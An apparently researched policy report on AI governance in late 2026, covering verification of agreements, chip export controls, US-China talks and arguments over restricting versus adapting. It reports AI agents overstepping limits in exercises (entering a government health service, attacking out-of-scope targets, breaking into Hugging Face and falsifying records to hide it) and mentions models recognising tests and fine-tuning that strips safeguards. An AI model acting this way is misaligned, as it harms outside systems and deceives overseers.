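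One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow its government. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. The trade-off does not fully explain why agreements fail, however, since the Iran deal of 2015 collapsed even though its inspections were working.

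Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply the same reasoning to 24 military technologies. They found that agreements had failed for almost every technology that was both widely used and hard to distinguish from its civilian version. They expect AI to fall into this group and think efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest rules on states' behaviour instead, because other states can observe it, although those states could then respond only after the harm had happened.

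Pessimism about verification is probably justified for rules about military uses of AI, but it is excessive for rules on large data centres. Inspectors who count chips or confirm that a site is switched off learn something about a country's computing power, but very little about its models.

### Devices that both sides can trust

Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that if monitoring revealed nothing except violations, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the monitoring as strict as necessary. Much of the research on AI verification is an attempt to design monitoring that reveals little else.

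Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices that both governments would examine before installation. Some would record data passing between chips, and others would measure power use. A small group of computers that both sides guard would analyse the recordings and report whether they match the declared work, so neither side's inspectors would see the models.

These devices would provide two of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. The others are security features in chips, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three layers each missed 30% of violations and failed independently, together they would miss less than 3%. A determined government would try to defeat all of them at once, so the real figure would be higher. Baker and colleagues warn that it will probably be possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial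 progress.

The two governments would still have to agree on who makes the devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes a way to reduce the trust they need. The inspecting side records the time and a hash of all data entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. If inspectors later have questions, the owner has to show that the declared work matches the hashes. This would help detect undeclared work, but the inspectors would still need another way to check that the declared work was allowed.

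Ansari argues that monitoring equipment can be adequate if tampering leaves traces that inspectors would find, even if the equipment isn't tamper-proof. The IAEA's seals work this way. A government with a specialised laboratory might alter a few chips, but it could hardly alter thousands. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more serious because it could affect every chip, so both sides would need to inspect the design and samples of the finished chips.

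Some proposed devices could also switch chips off remotely. This would make rules easier to enforce, but whoever controlled the switch would have great power over other countries' economies. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Devices that only monitor would probably be easier to accept in a first agreement.

### Which promises could governments check?

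The table assumes that two rival governments have agreed to admit inspectors. "Checkable now" means inspectors could begin with existing methods, though some gaps would remain.

| Commitment | Status | How inspectors would check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres and the number of chips in them | Checkable now | Visits, counts and cameras | Chips elsewhere |
| Keep declared chips switched off | Checkable now | Visits and power meters | Chips elsewhere |
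| Build no undeclared site with more than about 10,000 H100s | Checkable now, if nobody hides the site | Satellites, power records and sales records | Deliberate concealment |
| Do not publish a model's weights | Checkable now | Public sources | Anonymous releases |
| Keep chips in an agreed country, without regular visits | Checkable after development | Signed and timed replies from chips | Security of the chip's key |
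| Keep training runs at declared sites below a limit | Checkable after development | Compute accounting and re-running samples | Unverified chip-hours, especially at large sites |
| Use declared chips only for declared work | Checkable after development | Network taps, sensors and features in chips | Devices that both sides trust |
| Run an agreed test on the model that customers use | Checkable after development | Tests in a protected area of the chip | Large models and attacks by governments |
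| Keep weights inside a declared data centre | Checkable after development | Strong security and limits on outgoing data | Copies made earlier |
| Do no forbidden research at declared organisations | Checkable after development | Auditors and automated review of code | Work outside the monitored systems |
| Have no small undeclared cluster anywhere | Not checkable by any known means | Informants and intelligence may find some | Too many possible sites |
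| Keep a model below a stated level of dangerous ability | Not checkable by any known means | Tests can reveal abilities but not rule them out | Models that recognise tests |
| Delete every copy of a model | Not checkable by any known means | None | Copies leave no reliable trace |
| Do no forbidden research anywhere | Not checkable by any known means | Informants and intelligence may find some | Small experiments need few chips |

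## What have governments settled on AI, and what have they put off?

By the start of December 2026, governments had settled more about AI chips than about AI models. The United States required companies to get licences to sell advanced chips to China or rent them to Chinese customers abroad. It had also agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, although neither had said publicly what counted as an incident. No agreement between the two countries limited which models a developer could train, and the American government's main arrangement with the leading developers was voluntary.

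### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has changed the restrictions many times since. Their purpose is to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use to develop and run leading models, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The controls gain time, but the United States introduced them without setting a date or condition for ending them.

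| Date | American decision | Chinese access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits to catch chips designed to fit under the old ones | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licensing worldwide | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announcement that BIS will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
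| Summer 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, under licence | Looser |
| December 2025 | Sales of the stronger H200 allowed, under licence | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips abroad | Tighter |

Nvidia had designed the H20, a fairly weak chip, to sell in China under the earlier limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025, then allowed it that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, eight months after the H20 was blocked, President Trump agreed to sales of the H200 for 25%. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20 by the measure that BIS uses. Supporters of the change argued mostly that it would bring in revenue and keep Chinese developers on American hardware. They did little to address the original worry about what China might do with the chips.

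In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Alternating between bans and sales may give Washington the disadvantages of both, since the bans still push China to replace American chips and each round of sales undoes some of the delay that the bans were meant to cause.

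BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule on any sales. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting restricted chips through other countries. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licence terms and controlled exports of certain model weights. American companies and friendly governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration promised a replacement, which took 18 months to arrive. Until then the old rule formally remained in place, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

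### From buying chips to renting them

A Chinese company that cannot import a restricted chip can rent one in a data centre abroad and receive only the results. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A new rule closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

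BIS set the limit at 12 million units of *total processing performance*. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750, citing TechCrunch.

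The limit is strict for now. A training run that takes 90 days on 32,000 H100s would take more than ten years on 750. But if algorithms improved sixfold a year, then after about two years 750 chips could do the work that takes 32,000 today, so BIS would have to keep lowering the limit to keep it strict.

The rule counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system, which makes it harder for a Chinese developer to spread a large run over many small sites. It also covers chips already abroad. Their owners need permission to start renting them to Chinese customers above the limit, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Services that recommend products or posts are exempt. BIS will judge applications case by case, according to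 The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule is not a complete ban.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Most American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The rule also formally withdrew the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The United States therefore restricts a Chinese company's rental of 800 chips but no longer has a special export category for the weights of a model trained on 100,000 chips. American developers have commercial reasons to guard those weights, but if the government relies on those reasons, it leaves the decision to the developers.

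Officials could reopen the rule soon, since it is an interim rule and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, so opponents can argue in court that it does not have that power yet. The government was also divided. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation, and WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign of the division.

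The US administration faces outside pressure both for and against stricter controls. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have signalled that they will push for them. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, and the US-China trade truce expires on 10 January, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

### Did the controls slow China?

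US export controls have probably left China with far fewer advanced chips than it would otherwise have. Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's count, and chip smuggling suggests that buyers can't get all the chips they want legally. Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are probably "many years behind", though he is defending his own government's policy.

The effect on models looks much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, most of which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as proof that Chinese companies could build advanced models despite the controls.

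DeepSeek is a weaker example than it appears. It trained V3 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls and could sell to China until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. V3 shows what a good team could do with chips that the controls allowed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Clark is not neutral, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports strict controls, but the essay that criticises his company does not explain why more chips would not have helped DeepSeek.

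The essay also puts the cost to chip and equipment companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, without a breakdown, and notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. It predicted that the controls would prevent any shared framework for AI safety. Since then the two governments have started to talk about safety despite their continuing dispute over chips, but they have not agreed on any common standards, so the prediction may yet turn out right.

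Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, so any estimate of the months or years gained is a guess. A few months do little for safety unless governments use them, for example to build tools for verifying an agreement, and the controls do not require anyone to do so.

### An agreement to talk

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping first agreed to a government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, held its first session in the days before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in the Global Times article *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

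The White House published the results of the visit late on 25 September. It said the two governments would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again by November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's official account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), contains the same three points. The White House also announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua continued to call it AI.

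A more important difference is where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China wants the United Nations at the centre of global rules. A Foreign Ministry spokesman restated that position when a journalist asked whether the narrow agreement was closer to American ideas than to Chinese ones, and added that China was also willing to talk to Washington directly (Lianhe Zaobao, *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*). A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on the two countries to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*).

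China and the United States have not agreed on which decision about AI they are deferring. In the Saudi nuclear agreement, both sides know that the open question is whether to build an enrichment plant. On AI, China treats common rules as something still to be settled, while the United States denies that anything is left to settle.

### What counts as an incident?

The published texts contain no definition. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for a warning or what the warning would contain. By mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

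Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

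The choice of test matters for cases like one in June 2026, when a model entered restricted parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise at its American developer, OpenAI. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The case would not count under Triolo's test, because the computers were in neither the United States nor China. It would probably not count under Chan's either, because it caused no serious harm. But another government could mistake such an accident for an attack.

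Triolo also pointed out that a government can only pass on what it knows. Each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on when to send a warning.

Even with a clear definition, a government might prefer to keep quiet, because a warning would give a rival useful information about what a model can do and how its developer lost control of it. Inspectors are unwelcome for the same reason, on a larger scale. A government may still give a warning if it fears being blamed for an attack when the cause was an accident, and that fear will be strongest when the other side can already see the damage. The channel is therefore likely to work better for large accidents than for the near misses from which both countries could learn most.

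Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Neither government has promised to do anything about these subjects. The September agreement does not limit training runs, chips or the release of weights, and it gives neither side any inspection rights. Iran's memorandum with the United States included a freeze during the negotiations, but the American and Chinese governments have not agreed to one, so developers in both countries can continue as before while the talks last.

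### The November meeting

On 10 November Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned either subject.

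It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had announced a date for such a meeting. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported, and they discussed AI. But the public accounts describe a conversation between the leaders, not a session at which officials compared testing methods.

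Trump and Xi reached a general understanding on AI. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. China's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

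Bessent described a more specific result on 20 November, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He gave two different versions of this in the same interview, first referring to "any military decisions" and then to "no major military operation" starting without a human. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would violate the first version but might be allowed under the second if a person had ordered the battle.

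TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Checking would be very difficult because the same weapon may be able to fire with or without a person's approval, and the difference may be a software setting that an officer could change after an inspection. The promise resembles one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is broader and vaguer. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

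### Laws that start later

Domestic law can bind developers in a way these talks do not, but many of its duties have not started. In the United States, Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the country's lead. On 29 September 2026 he signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to reports by AP and Forbes. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. If an auditor finds that a company is ignoring its own procedures and the company does nothing, the accord provides no penalty.

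The European Union chose binding rules and phased them in. Its AI Act became law in August 2024. Bans on a few uses took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and these duties are the parts of the law that bear most directly on mass harm.

The EU has put off the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications or controls a medical device. The first of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported that month. It also moved the duties for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Officials had argued that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

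This is a better kind of deferral than the American one, because the duties start on a fixed date even if nobody votes again. Companies know what to prepare for, and those who want a further delay have to win a majority for it. But they have already won one delay, and if the standards are late again they can make the same argument.

New York's RAISE Act also applies from a fixed date, 1 January 2027, and requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These reports could supply some of the information needed for the US-China channel, but they would go to New York officials, and the federal government would still have to decide whether to share the information with China.

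### Where developers decide

While governments wait, the companies that build the strongest AI models decide who may use the models' most dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities, to selected organisations. In September OpenAI restricted access to the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities, according to OpenAI and a September report by Axios.

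Restricted access can be a sensible way to stage a release. A model that finds software flaws is useful to whoever gets it first, so restricting access gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. How much this helps depends on how long the developer's lead lasts and how quickly the defenders work.

The lead appears to be short. On 7 August, four months after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it confirmed this on 1 September. The two companies measure risk differently, so this is only a rough sign that a rival had caught up. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which would put a downloadable model as strong as Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. That lag was measured on earlier models and may not hold for this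 one, but a hospital that takes a year to update its software should not rely on a longer one. Bessent says that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models, although he did not say how capable these are.

The restrictions also depend on software that blocks certain requests. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a fully simulated network with those filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

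Limiting the number of customers does not address what happens inside the developer's own systems. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and falsified records to try to hide it. The Australian case also began in one of OpenAI's internal exercises. In both cases the risk arose before any decision about release, a stage that neither the chip controls nor the incident channel was designed to regulate.

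### Settled and deferred questions

The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Subject | What is settled | What is deferred | Until when | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China | Licences for chips up to the H200 | Whether to allow stronger chips or fewer sales | No date | Current limits stay until BIS changes them |
| Renting chips to Chinese companies | Licence needed above about 750 H100s | Final form of the rule | Comments close on 19 January 2027; no date for a final rule | The interim rule stays in force |
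| American exports of model weights | The special control is gone | Any replacement | No date | No special licence; developers decide |
| US-China incident channel | Both governments want one | Definition of an incident, staff and response | No date | Each government decides whether to warn the other |
| Military use of AI | Human involvement, at least in major operations, by Bessent's account | Definitions and verification | No date | Each government interprets the promise for itself |
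| Limits on training or releasing models, between the US and China | Nothing | Whether to have any | No date | Developers may go ahead |
| American federal rules for the strongest models | A voluntary accord with six companies | Binding duties | No date | Companies decide, within state law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duties for large developers | Their start | 1 January 2027 | They start automatically |
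| High-risk uses in the EU | The duties themselves | Their start | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | They start automatically |
| Strongest cyber abilities | Two developers restrict access | Wider release | When each developer chooses | The developer decides, until a rival releases an equivalent |

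## Does the missing chokepoint argue for acting sooner or for waiting?

The missing chokepoint is a reason to act sooner on the release of dangerous model weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. It is a weaker reason to limit training early. A large training run still takes months and thousands of chips, so governments could wait to limit such runs if they first built the means to notice one in time. People on both sides mostly agree that dangerous abilities will spread, but they disagree about how much harm would follow, how well controls would work, and whether governments would make use of a delay.

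### The case for early controls

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, set out a detailed plan for early controls. They want to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states. They do not expect to keep them from China, because security good enough to stop a superpower's spies could take years to build and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

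Their best argument is about irreversibility. If a developer publishes a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the ability is "irreversibly proliferated", whereas a developer that wrongly withholds the model can still publish it later. The decision to build on wild land has the same structure. But with AI, keeping the option open means withholding the weights, which requires a rule if some developers would rather publish. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

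A developer that shares a model's weights with a limited group may soon lose the option of withholding them from everyone else. In 2023 Meta made its Llama model available to researchers on request, and the weights appeared online a week later (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

The second part of the case concerns advanced AI chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would confirm the disposal of old ones. Chips could also report their location and stop working if they were moved to a forbidden country. Export-control offices already do some of this work, so the licensing could start quickly.

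It would be easier to start now, while a few companies make almost all the chips. Chips sold without tracking features will stay in use for years, and new suppliers may appear that no Western government can regulate. The plan's supporters also hope that China would copy it, because neither government gains if terrorists get the chips. They compare this to American help in securing Russian nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

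The argument about release is stronger than the one about chips, because a licensing system designed to track large shipments could easily miss the few dozen chips needed to run a finished model. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that computing power largely determines what AI can do, citing a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This correlation is a good reason to think a terrorist group could not train a leading model, but it doesn't show that the group could not use a published one.

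They also concede that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution to misuse and mainly gives governments time to make society more resilient. The case for early controls therefore depends partly on how governments use that time.

### The case against restriction

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments could not keep enforcing limits on who can build capable AI models and would do damage by trying. The methods for building these models are already public, and rich organisations and governments can easily afford the training. As training costs fall, officials would have to watch more and more people.

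The history of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, supports this. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in computing power, according to an estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3, so a regulator that had set its threshold at GPT-3 would have gone from supervising one developer to supervising 29 within four years.

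After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think controls can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most. To delay it longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then customers' access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of controls to say where they would stop.

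Hendrycks and his co-authors have answered part of this question. They would ban the release of only the most dangerous weights, and they prefer holding developers liable for serious misuse to licensing each model. But their ban applies at a fixed level of capability, so officials would have to enforce it against more developers as more of them reached that level, however narrow they meant it to be.

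Restriction also concentrates power. If only a few companies may offer advanced models, thousands of products will rely on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Windows. Outside researchers would also lose the close access to models that safety research needs. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden. If a restricted model leaks after several years, everyone gets it at once, and society has had little practice dealing with weaker versions.

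In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a related argument from the perspective of countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI uses. Gomes argues that if the United States and its allies restricted open-weight models without offering an alternative, users elsewhere would depend on foreign providers or turn to unsupervised sources. Some activity would then go unobserved, and the risk might not fall.

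The evidence for this displacement is mixed. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, so buyers do look for ways around controls. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. But an employee who ignores an office rule is a poor model for a terrorist looking for help with a pathogen, and neither figure shows that restrictions increase dangerous activity.

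A better argument in the paper is that closed models have some of the same weaknesses as open ones. Researchers used OpenAI's own service to retrain one of its closed models on as few as ten harmful examples, which removed the model's safeguards for less than $0.20. However, OpenAI can screen such requests or close the account, which nobody can do with a published model. Gomes still wants governments to regulate models, and his paper proposes putting controls in the chips and creating an international body similar to the IAEA.

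The two camps therefore disagree less than they appear to. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls a "modest intervention" and accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They object mainly to relying on restriction, because a single breakthrough that makes training cheap could then leave a government with no other defence. This is a good objection to using controls instead of preparing, but it is weaker when the controls give a government a few more months to prepare.

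### Using the delay to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, bases a policy on those months. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments and companies know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences.

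She distinguishes rules about the largest training runs, which affect only a few developers, from rules about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which have to cover more people every year. She argues that if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling in the same way, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

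Officials get more time to prepare if developers keep a model closed for longer, or if researchers predict a dangerous ability before it appears. Suppose open models are five months behind closed ones, and officials recognise a new danger one month after a closed model acquires it. They then have four months to prepare. If researchers had predicted the danger two months before it appeared, officials would have seven. Better forecasting can therefore add as much time as a restriction, without taking anything away from ordinary users.

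Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible preparations by the point at which they prevent harm. In the case of a cyberattack on a power company:

- *Avoidance* makes the attack less likely, for example through agreements between countries to prosecute the attackers.
- *Defence* makes it less likely to succeed, for example by repairing software or by using AI to spot intruders.
- *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards, through spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

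These measures don't depend on controlling who has the model, so they still work when there is no chokepoint. They also preserve the model's benefits, whereas refusing all questions about virology makes a model less useful to students and to scientists who study disease, as well as to terrorists.

When to start a preparation depends on how long it takes. A company can install a software update within days, but a new vaccine factory takes years. If open models lag by only four to seven months, governments have to start the slower preparations before the capability appears. Toner thought in 2025 that the time to prepare for one biological danger had already begun. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

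Toner does not claim that adaptation will be enough. If AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less confident that society could adapt to losing control of AI systems.

Adaptation is also politically harder than restriction. A government can restrict a company with one order, but adaptation requires money and work from many agencies, hospitals, utilities and software developers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little of this work. A promise to adapt can easily become an excuse for doing nothing, so it should be judged by what defenders do.

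### Did defenders use the time in 2026?

The best test so far is the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws.

Organisations with paid engineers used the time well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. By mid-November Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Part of that increase reflects how many more flaws AI tools now find, but Microsoft did repair them, at several times its earlier pace.

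Volunteers who maintain free software had a harder time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By 22 May, the company had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow, because it normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw.

Few of those fixes appear in the public record. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's list by 9 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Mozilla alone had fixed more flaws than that in a single version of Firefox.

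The true share of repaired flaws is probably higher than 217 in 37,966, or about 0.6%. Some findings are minor, about 1,650 are duplicates, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Others may not be real problems. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Still, these explanations would have to account for a great many findings before the repair rate looked good.

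Bruce Schneier, a security expert, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he also found something "fishy" in the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. If he is right about Mythos, defenders never had much of a head start, because attackers could already have used comparable tools.

Attackers are also getting faster. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation in which an AI agent turns a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone slow to install it becomes an easier target. Keeping a flaw secret also offers limited protection, because others may find it. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have seen several cases in which another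 researcher independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified.

Defenders benefit from finding a software flaw first only if they can repair it and get users to install the repair. Attackers need to do neither, which weakens the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that automated tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders.

However, the danger may be smaller than the number of unfixed flaws implies. Hackaday reported that the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited includes only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it could trace to Anthropic. Defenders may therefore be able to concentrate on a small share of the flaws, if they can tell which ones attackers will choose.

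Overall, the head start helped large software companies much more than volunteers. Comparable figures are lacking for hospitals, power companies and local governments, which might be the slowest to update. Paying more maintainers would clearly help, since people can now find flaws much faster than they can repair them. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, is trying another approach by letting customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. This saves time, but a bad patch could cause a new problem.

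### The waiting model with AI-like numbers

The simple model of waiting from earlier shows how a missing chokepoint affects the decision. The table keeps its values (a 30% chance of danger, a loss of 100 from harm and a loss of 20 from controls), so never controlling the capability still leads to an average loss of 30. The chances that the capability spreads and that controls work are also assumptions, not estimates for AI.

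| Situation | Chance of irreversible spread during the wait | Chance that controls work | Cost of controlling now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread, good controls | 5% | 90% | 23.0 | 10.1 |
| Fast spread, good controls | 70% | 90% | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Fast spread, weak controls | 70% | 50% | 35.0 | 27.3 |
| Waiting with preparation that costs 2 and succeeds | 40% | 90% | – | 19.4 |

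A missing chokepoint makes the capability spread faster, which is a reason not to wait. Raising the chance of spread from 5% to 70% makes waiting slightly worse than controlling now. But a missing chokepoint also makes controls less likely to work. When their chance of working falls to 50%, controlling now has an expected loss of 35, which is higher than that of waiting or never controlling at all.

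So the lack of a chokepoint does not by itself favour acting sooner or waiting. If the chance of spread is 70%, controlling now is the best choice only if controls work at least 87% of the time. Supporters of early action tend to stress the first effect and their critics the second, and both can be right about the effect they describe.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, even controls that worked half the time would be worth introducing at once, at an average cost of 170 compared with about 257 for waiting. Controls that worked only 9% of the time would be enough to make early action cost less on average than waiting. This probably explains much of the disagreement, because a person who fears a pandemic made with AI will accept weak and expensive controls that seem absurd to someone who expects ordinary cybercrime.

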